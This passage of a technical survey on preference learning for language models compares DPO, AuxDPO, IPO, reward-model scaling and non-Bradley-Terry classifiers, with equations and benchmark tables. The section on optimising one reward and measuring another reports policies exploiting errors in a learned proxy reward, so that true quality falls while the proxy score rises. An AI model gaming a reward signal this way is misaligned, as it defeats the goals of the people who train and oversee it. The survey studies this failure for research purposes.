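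Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of people prefer the middle response to the worst, and fitting this preference requires a positive $\theta$. But 73% prefer the best response to the middle one and 88% prefer it to the worst, and fitting these preferences requires a negative $\theta$. Whether training makes $\theta$ positive or negative therefore depends on how often each pair is compared. The table gives the results for 50 comparisons of the middle response with the worst and 5 of each other pair, and for 10 comparisons of every pair. AuxDPO is the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose.

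| Method | Best, middle, worst (counts 5, 5, 50) | Average reward | Best, middle, worst (counts 10 each) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.895 | 0.48, 0.21, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.969 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 1.03 |
| AuxDPO | 0.51, 0.19, 0.30 | 1.199 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With the uneven counts, DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the average reward below its starting value. The reported values match the exact optimum at $\tau=1$ for unlimited data weighted by these counts, so sampling noise doesn't explain the result. Poor coverage doesn't explain it either, because the starting policy gives each response a probability of one third and the data include every pair. When the other two pairs are compared 5 times each, DPO moves in the wrong direction once the middle and worst responses are compared more than 18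 times.

IPO changes direction at the same count. It loses less reward mainly because a given $\tau$ moves it only about a quarter as far.

RLHF avoids the problem here if its reward model is accurate. A separate reward model isn't limited to the policy's single parameter, so it can learn the three scores correctly whatever the counts. At $\tau=1$, the best policy of this form then has $\theta$ close to −1 and an average reward of 1.42. This comparison favours RLHF, though, because a real reward model also has a limited number of parameters and could make projection errors too.

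### How AuxDPO repairs the example

AuxDPO starts from what RLHF would do with the same restricted policy. If $\tau$ is large, the policy stays close to the reference policy, and the best parameters are approximately

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\tau}F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the reference policy's parameters, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to them, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy changes with the parameters. The reward affects the result only through the expectation, so RLHF gives the same policy for any two reward functions whose difference $\delta(y)$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\delta(y)\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]=0$.

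AuxDPO adds an offset $\delta(y)$ to each of DPO's implicit scores during training. The sum of score and offset can match any true reward, so the projection error disappears. The offsets can't include any part of the reward that would change the RLHF policy, so the policy's parameters have to account for that part.

In the example, the gradients for the best, middle and worst responses are −1, 1 and 0, so the constraint requires the best and middle responses to have the same offset. Their true score difference of 1 must then come from the policy, which gives $2\tau\theta=-1$, or $\theta=-0.5$ at $\tau=1$. The offset of the worst response accounts for the rest of the misfit. The counts no longer affect the result, so AuxDPO reaches the same policy in both halves of the table. But it goes only half as far as the exact RLHF optimum, because the approximation is poor at $\tau=1$.

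For a dataset of $n$ comparisons, AuxDPO learns $2n$ offsets and replaces the strict constraint with a penalty:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\Delta_i+\delta_{w,i}-\delta_{l,i}\big)+\lambda\left\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\delta_{w,i}\,g_{w,i}+\delta_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}\big)\right\|^2.$$

$\Delta_i$ is DPO's implicit score difference for comparison $i$, $g$ is the gradient of the reference policy's log-probability for a response, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

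Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each and an answer key. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback's general preferences, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO, 47.2% with IPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

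They also measured how often each model gave the better response a higher probability, on MMLU-Pro and on the preference benchmark RewardBench 2. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve comparisons. Relative to the untrained model, training Qwen3 0.6B on UltraFeedback lowered its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 8% with DPO and raised it by 18% with AuxDPO.

It is less clear that AuxDPO helps for the reason the theory gives. If a model has more trainable parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients are generally linearly independent, so only zero offsets satisfy the constraint. Such a model can also match any scores on the training responses, at least approximately, so its restrictions matter mainly for responses outside the training set. The large-model version therefore applies the penalty one batch at a time and keeps the offsets away from zero.

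An offset for each response also lets the loss fit a wrong label without changing the policy, so some of the gain on UltraFeedback may come from tolerance of label noise. This tolerance is unlikely to explain the gain from training on MMLU-Pro, because those labels come from the answer key. Training with unconstrained offsets would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published ablations vary the number of trainable parameters instead.

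### Why DPO often leaves the rejected response more likely

An earlier paper, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), measured the ranking accuracy of trained models, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the public models tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

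They also used the formula for the optimal policy to calculate the ranking accuracy a perfectly trained model would achieve, given the share of raters who preferred each response in a pair. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, Zephyr 7B DPO had a ranking accuracy of 42%, whereas the ideal was 99% at the median value of $\tau$ they tried. Part of the shortfall comes from length, since preferred responses are often longer and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Correcting for length raised the accuracy to 54%, against an ideal of 98%.

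The reference policy's initial ranking of the responses explains much of the remaining error. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO has corrected the order exactly when its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\tau c)$. At $\tau=0.1$, the loss must fall from its initial value of 0.69 to 0.13 if $c=20$, and to 0.007 if $c=50$. Gaps of this size are not unusual for responses of several hundred tokens. When the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF, the model with the lowest validation loss had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs.

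All of this can happen even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The ideal figure is calculated on the assumption that the model holds, and each pair is treated separately, so two comparisons never constrain a third. The figure may also be too high, because it is based on the split among a few raters with no correction for sampling error.

Higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better responses. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

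A language model's implicit scores can also rank responses accurately even when the model can't generate good ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using prompts that each described a graph. The preferred response was a Hamiltonian cycle (a route that visits every vertex once and returns to the start), and the rejected response was not. After training with the Bradley-Terry loss, the implicit scores of a 1-billion-parameter language model picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. However, the trained language model did not generate a single correct route.

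This is possible because, by their theorem, a policy can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin $m$ without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{m/\tau}$. For a margin of 1 at $\tau=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy gives correct responses a total probability of one in a trillion, the trained policy may still give them only about one in 45 million.

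Implicit scores are often less accurate on ordinary text. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on UltraFeedback, starting from the same language models. The implicit ones relied more on particular words, so they usually did worse on paraphrased or translated responses, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit scores of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model were right on 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for a separate reward model of similar size. The two models come from different developers, so differences in training data may explain some of the gap.

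Later methods take opposite approaches to misranked pairs. *FocalPO* (2025) gives them less weight and concentrates on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Yang and colleagues instead add a margin to push the preferred response ahead. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, their method won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates were closer, at 25.2% and 24.6%. These win rates don't measure how many misranked pairs either method corrected.

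### Logistic and squared losses on summaries

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, compared DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss on a realistic task, training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the model's summaries with those of the initial policy. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. Summary quality then peaked after about 2,000 steps and collapsed under the logistic loss, but remained stable under the squared loss.

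The paper's theory attributes the difference to curvature, which determines how sharply the loss rises as the policy moves away from its best value. The logistic loss flattens out as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so a nearly minimal loss no longer guarantees a nearly optimal policy. By the end of training, the average gap was about 73 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss. The paper reports curvatures of 0.00066 for the logistic loss and 2.0 for the squared loss, but these are for the gap multiplied by each loss's scale parameter. The theorem uses the curvatures for the gap itself, which are about 0.000007 and 0.5.

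At the logistic loss's setting of $\tau=0.1$, a gap of 73 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.9%. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses also fell sharply during training, so the model must have moved probability to responses outside the data. The collapse therefore fits the earlier explanation that seemingly unanimous preferences overwhelm the KL penalty, and limited coverage makes this worse.

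The experiment can't isolate the effect of the Bradley-Terry assumption. The labels come from people, so they may contain both noise and preferences that no set of scores can fit, and the only measure of quality is another language model's judgment. Changing the loss also changes both its curvature and the size of its target gap. The researchers did tune the scale of each loss separately, so the collapse isn't just the result of one poor setting.

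### Optimising one reward and measuring another

RLHF can fail in a related way when the policy exploits errors in a learned reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this by replacing human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

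The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(a-bd),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(a-b\log d).$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$. The researchers chose this curve from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

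Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In this setup, a KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy.

The gold labels contain neither cycles nor random noise. Gao and colleagues show that the decline cannot be explained by a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent noise, if the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. In that case, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score, but by less than the proxy score rises. The decline must come from another kind of error, such as errors that grow larger on the unusual responses that optimisation favours.

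In a small model with hand-set errors, the effect of optimisation depends strongly on which responses the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies whose largest errors are the same size. The first overrates poor responses that are initially rare. Optimising it raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, but further optimisation lowers it to 0.40. The second proxy's largest error is on a response that is already common, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start. The experiment involves no trained classifier, so the true reward can rise and then fall even without a Bradley-Terry fit.

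Over-optimisation also occurs with a learned reward trained without the Bradley-Terry loss. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to predict an expert model's scores directly. The policy over-optimised this proxy within 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and again after each proxy update.

A trained classifier can make many errors even when scores can fit the labels perfectly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold model. Training raised the proxy's agreement with the gold model from 73.6% to 85.7%, so the two still disagreed on about one pair in seven.

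*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that the Bradley-Terry loss captures only the order of responses, so the learned reward can differ from the gold reward by any amount. This is true if the labels always favour the response with the higher gold score, but labels drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities also contain information about the size of the score differences.

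*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested both deterministic and random labels. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on those labels. With deterministic labels, the response with the higher gold score always won. With random labels, the winner was drawn with the Bradley-Terry probability, which reversed 33.6% of the deterministic labels. The random draw adds label noise, but the preferences still follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

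In both conditions, the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation without noise and about 95% to 96% with it, although for the smallest proxy with noisy labels a curve in $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The researchers also prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain is at most proportional to

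$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Raising $K$ above about $\log(pM)$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

This design separates label noise from the other causes better than the earlier designs do, but it doesn't separate limited coverage from distribution shift. Each response appears in only one comparison, so no chain of comparisons links two pairs, and the proxy has to generalise to rank responses from different pairs. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt, so denser comparisons might give a different curve. Replacing only the gold model with a judge that has a known amount of triangle-curl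 could test the Bradley-Terry assumption directly.

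## Experiments that replace the Bradley-Terry classifier

If giving each response a single score causes the error, a classifier without that restriction should avoid it. Such classifiers do avoid it on data that researchers built to contain preference cycles. On standard benchmarks the gains are mostly a point or two, and these benchmarks contain few comparisons that could reveal the error.

### Extensions that keep a single score

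Some alternatives change the labels but leave the constraint in place. Labelers may find two responses equally good, and the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for that. Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 adds a threshold $\eta$ that a response's perceived lead must exceed for it to win:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \eta), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A \succ B) - P(B \succ A).$$

With $\eta = \log 2$, two responses with equal scores each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. *TODO* (2024) builds on this work to train language models on wins, losses and ties. Tie labels can distinguish a pair of equally good responses from a pair on which people have opposing preferences. But the probabilities still depend only on the score difference, so those for A against B and B against C determine those for A against C, and the model cannot represent cyclic preferences.

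Multi-attribute models rate qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* discusses one, ArmoRM, which needs annotations for each quality and takes a weighted sum of the ratings. Even if the weights vary with the prompt, each response still gets a single total, so additivity still holds. The model could produce a cycle only if the weights changed with the pair of responses being compared, as they did with the pairs in Tversky's experiments.

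### The cost of reading both responses

A joint classifier removes the constraint completely, but it has to process every pair. Comparing five responses takes 10 evaluations, or 20 if developers show each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. Comparing 500 responses takes 124,750 evaluations, while a scalar classifier needs only 500. Developers who only want the best response could run a knockout tournament with 499 comparisons, but if the preferences are cyclic, the winner may depend on how the responses are paired.

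*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also objects that the design of joint classifiers is arbitrary. Some designs put a new output layer on the last token, while Munos and colleagues prompt the language model to choose the better of two summaries and read the answer from one token's output. Shuffling the two responses during training reduces order effects but does not remove them.

### Comparing vectors instead of scores

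The General Preference Model, which the same paper proposes, reads each response once, like a scalar classifier, but gives it a vector. With two numbers per response, $A = (a_1, a_2)$ and $B = (b_1, b_2)$, the log-odds are

$$\ell_{AB} = \lambda\,(a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1).$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of this expression, a skew-symmetric form, so the model's predictions for the two orders always agree. The network computes the scale $\lambda$ from the prompt. Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of numbers, each with its own scale, and the model sums the results. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the model in reinforcement learning, traces the idea to older generalisations of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk.

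If every vector has length 1, each response is a point on a circle at some angle $\theta$, and the formula becomes $\ell_{AB} = \lambda \sin(\theta_B - \theta_A)$. A response therefore beats any response less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then A is 120 degrees behind B, B is 120 degrees behind C, and C is 120 degrees behind A. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, so with $\lambda = 0.8$ all three log-odds equal $\log 2$, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The best fit that Bradley-Terry scores can give to these preferences is a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

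Two comparisons no longer determine the third. A gap of 60 degrees has the same sine as one of 120, so with $\lambda = 0.8$, either gap makes A beat B with probability 2/3, and the same goes for B and C. Depending on which gaps the classifier uses, A beats C with probability 2/3, 1/2 or 1/3. The Bradley-Terry model would insist on 0.80. (Larger values of $\lambda$ allow other predictions, which approach 0.80 as the angles shrink.)

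This freedom is useful only if the data contain information about how A compares with C. If no labeler compared them, the vector classifier's prediction depends on how the network generalises from other responses, and it may be less accurate than the Bradley-Terry value when preferences are close to additive.

If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a difference of scores, $\lambda(a_1 - b_1)$. The paper proves that $2n$ numbers per response are enough to match any log-odds among $n$ responses. For three responses, two numbers per response are enough. In the earlier example, 55% of people prefer the short response 1 to each long response, and 95% prefer response 2 to the flawed response 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the vectors (0.07, −0.20), (1, 0) and (0, 2.94) for responses 1, 2 and 3 reproduce all three preferences.

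The trained version fixes the length of every vector at 1 for stability, which reduces this flexibility. On a circle, if response 1 beats the other two by equal log-odds, the log-odds between those two can be at most twice as large, but in the example they are almost fifteen times as large. Adding two numbers to each response's vector solves the problem, because they can make up the rest of the required length without affecting any comparison.

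### Results on constructed cycles

To test the General Preference Model, the researchers built four datasets of 216 to 363 instances from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. They changed which quality decided the preference from pair to pair, so that the preferences formed cycles. They trained the General Preference Model and a Bradley-Terry classifier on these data for 50 epochs, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The General Preference Model reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets. The Bradley-Terry classifier reached about 62% on three of them and 50% on the fourth.

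Any strict ranking of three responses whose preferences form a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right. The Bradley-Terry classifier's 62% accuracy is therefore close to the 66.7% maximum for a model that ranks responses by score, although the paper's abstract compares it to random guessing. The 38-point gap between this result and the replacement's perfect accuracy comes mostly from how the researchers built the data. The perfect accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes its test set as the training dataset with different comparison pairs.

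### A score plus a cyclic part

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a vector classifier has trouble when one response beats every member of a cycle. This could plausibly happen, for instance, when one answer is correct and three wrong ones differ in style.

A single circle can't represent both a cycle of responses and a dominant response that beats all of them. A response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, so the whole cycle would have to fit within half a turn. That is impossible, because the order of the angles within half a turn is a ranking. Four numbers per response give two circles, so one can represent the cycle and the other can make the dominant response beat every response in it.

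The second part of their theorem states that for any fixed vector size, there is some cycle for which no vector can represent a response that beats every member. The proof shows this only for particular positions of the cycle's members. Other positions might still work, and the paper's own construction with four numbers handles cycles of any length. The claim does hold if the vectors must match exact log-odds. A balanced cycle of $2d+1$ responses, in which each response's log-odds against the others average zero, can span all $2d$ dimensions. The vectors then sum to zero, so the log-odds of any further response against the members also sum to zero, and it can't beat all of them. With two more dimensions, a further response can beat them all.

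Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

$$\ell_{AB} = (r_A - r_B) + \lambda\,(a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1).$$

A dominant response can now simply have a high score. The split uses a known decomposition, in which a response's score is its average log-odds against all responses and the remainder averages to zero for each response. In the example with the short answer, the scores are 0.13, 0.91 and −1.05, so the score part ranks response 2 first. The remainder is a cycle in which response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 1, each by log-odds of 0.98. Adding this cycle to the score part restores the majority's preference for response 1.

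Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model doesn't separate the parts this cleanly. The cyclic part averages to zero only if the vectors do. In one trained model, each vector had length 1, but their average was about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53, so the cyclic part also included some of the overall ranking.

They tested the hybrid on constructed sets of four responses, three in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. The classifiers first learned to recognise the dominant response, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers per response and reached higher final accuracy. The two-number version of that model failed to learn the cycle, as the theorem predicts. Four numbers are enough in principle, so the hybrid's advantage over the four-number version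 must come from easier training. The researchers report no result for a Bradley-Terry classifier on these data, but it could get at most five of the six pairs in each set right.

### Small gains on standard benchmarks

Both papers also trained classifiers on about 80,000 preference pairs from the public Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench or its successor, RewardBench 2. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the best vector size for each model.

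| Benchmark and base model | Source | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
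| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The one large gain, 7.4 points for the General Preference Model with Gemma 2B, shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues retrained both classifiers. Most of the change came from the Bradley-Terry classifier, which scored 4.9 points higher after retraining.

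On RewardBench 2, the hybrid with Gemma 2B beat the best General Preference Model by 1.23 points and the Bradley-Terry classifier by 1.70. The published percentages imply about 1,865 prompts in six domains of unequal size, which gives each average a standard error of about 1.3 points. The paper reports neither a prompt-by-prompt comparison, which would be more precise, nor repeated training runs with different random seeds. Small design choices affect the hybrid's score about as much as the cyclic part does. With Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the unit-length rule raised the hybrid's average by 0.58 points when each vector had four numbers and lowered it by 0.97 when each had two.

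Huang and colleagues emphasise the Ties domain, which tests whether a classifier ranks several valid answers above the wrong ones without favouring one valid answer too strongly. The hybrid beat Bradley-Terry there by 1.97 points with Gemma and 0.98 with Llama, or two prompts and one prompt out of 102. Ties are also different from cyclic preferences, because equal scores can represent a tie.

### Could these benchmarks reveal the error?

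RewardBench pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. In most of RewardBench 2, the classifier has to pick the best of four responses. Both benchmarks count only comparisons between the preferred response and a rejected one, not how the classifier ranks the rejected responses against each other. The compared pairs form a star with no closed loop, so their labels can't contain a cycle or any measurable curl. A scalar classifier could get every prompt right by giving the preferred response the highest score.

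Such a benchmark could still show that a classifier ranks the wrong response first. If the example with the short answer were a test item labelled by majority preference, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores would be marked wrong because they rank response 2 first. But questions in domains such as mathematics and factuality have correct answers, so their labels are unlikely to depend on how a divided population votes. Accuracy also doesn't measure errors in the predicted probabilities.

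The benchmarks therefore can't show whether cyclic preferences explain the gains. Conflicting training labels may distort a scalar classifier's scores even on clear-cut cases, and vectors may reduce this distortion. Or the extra outputs may make training easier. Telling these explanations apart would take a benchmark built on closed triangles of human votes, like the curl test described earlier.

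### Better classifier or better training algorithm?

The two papers also used their classifiers to train language models with self-play preference optimisation (SPPO). The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the classifier estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then makes the likely winners more probable, and the process repeats for three rounds.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compared the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language-model judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. In all 12 combinations of classifier size, algorithm and round, the General Preference Model led to a higher raw win rate than the Bradley-Terry classifier. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. Models trained with it wrote longer responses, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. The researchers suggest that vectors may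 better capture the value of comprehensive answers. In a separate test that normalised for length during training, the corrected win rates were nearly equal, at 45.55% and 45.51%.

The paper also introduces General Preference Optimization, an algorithm that replaces the win rate with the average log-odds against the current policy's responses. Even a perfect classifier would not be enough to put the short answer first in this example. If the policy starts out uniform, response 2 has average log-odds of 0.91 and response 1 only 0.13, so the first round favours response 2. Response 1 starts to gain on response 2 only when the flawed response 3 makes up less than about 7% of the policy's output. In theory, the average policy over many rounds is guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium, but the experiments ran for only three rounds.

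Huang and colleagues also changed the algorithm. Their dynamic version, DSPPO, multiplies the score part by $1 + w_t$ and the cyclic part by $1 - w_t$ in round $t$, where $w_t = \lambda/\sqrt{t}$. Here $\lambda$ is a setting of the weight schedule, unrelated to the scale of the vectors. The table gives the results after three rounds for a policy that starts from Llama 3.1 8B. AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates, and MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale.

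| Benchmark | Classifier built on | Bradley-Terry, SPPO | General Preference Model, SPPO | Hybrid, SPPO | Hybrid, DSPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2B | 40.08% | 40.25% | 43.00% | 44.75% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 40.56% | 41.14% | 40.62% | 41.90% |
| Arena-Hard | Gemma 2B | 40.9% | 42.1% | 43.6% | 46.8% |
| Arena-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% | 41.2% | 44.6% | 44.7% |
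| MT-Bench | Gemma 2B | 8.08 | 7.70 | 8.11 | 8.24 |
| MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.99 | 7.55 | 8.21 | 7.86 |

With the algorithm held fixed, replacing Bradley-Terry with the hybrid raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 2.9 points for the Gemma classifier and 0.06 points for the Llama classifier. Switching from SPPO to DSPPO then added 1.8 and 1.3 points, respectively. On Arena-Hard, replacing the classifier contributed 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained with Gemma. In a further experiment with a larger policy, Gemma 2 9B, the hybrid with DSPPO scored 52.2% and Bradley-Terry with SPPO scored 48.8%, but this comparison changes both the classifier and the algorithm.

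The schedule makes it doubtful that cycles explain even the combined gain. With $\lambda = 1$, the setting used, the first round doubles the scores and ignores the cyclic part. The second and third rounds give the cyclic part 29% and 42% of its normal weight, and the scores 171% and 158% of theirs. DSPPO may therefore work by enlarging the score differences. The paper doesn't test this by applying the same multipliers to a plain Bradley-Terry classifier.

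Another of its experiments suggests that the "cyclic" part also measures general quality. With $\lambda = -2$, the scores have a negative weight in all three rounds, so training works against them. The policy's win rate still rose from 33.1% to 37.3%, which would be unlikely if the signal contained only cycles.

The benchmark results are also weak evidence of which classifier trains the better policy. On RewardBench 2, the hybrid built on Llama scored more than 13 points higher than the one built on Gemma, but the policy trained with the Gemma hybrid had the higher AlpacaEval win rate.

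### The case for keeping scores

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that accurate preference probabilities are unnecessary. Best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would select the same response.

This is correct, but RLHF also depends on the distances between scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\tau$, and an uneven transformation would change how the policy divides its probability among good responses. The argument also assumes that a true reward exists, which rules out cyclic preferences.

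The theorem gives weak guarantees for noisy labels. Even under favourable assumptions, it guarantees the right order for at most 60% of pairs when a classifier agrees with 99% of the annotations, and for about 11% when agreement is 95%. Real classifiers can do much better than these lower bounds.

One proposed alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss is ordinary classification. Each comparison is split into two separate examples, with one response labelled as a winner and the other as a loser, and the classifier learns the probability that a response wins against a typical opponent. The log-odds of that probability are the response's score.

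Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. A simulated annotator labelled the responses using "golden" reward models. It picked the response with the higher golden reward with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. The number of annotations ranged from 5,000 to 40,000. The classifiers were small neural networks or decision-tree ensembles that took Gemma 2B embeddings as input. The researchers measured the golden reward of the best of 500 responses.

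Ordinary classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry classifier, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. The Bradley-Terry classifier did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In a further test, comparing responses to different prompts worked better than the usual comparisons within a prompt, mainly when the responses to one prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons might be much harder for human labelers than for a golden reward model.

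The annotator's formula is the Bradley-Terry model with scores multiplied by $\beta$. The Bradley-Terry classifier therefore used the correct model of preferences but still performed worse in many settings, so a correct model doesn't guarantee the best choice of response when the data are noisy. Sun and colleagues suggest that a response's overall win rate is easier to learn because it varies less than the probabilities for individual pairs. But the labels contain no curl, so the experiments don't test how either method performs on preferences that no scores fit.

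Ordinary classification would not correct the error in the example with the short answer. When every pair is compared equally often, it ranks responses by overall win rate, so it puts response 2 first, as the Bradley-Terry classifier does. If some pairs are compared more often than others, it may do worse, because it does not account for the strength of a response's opponents.
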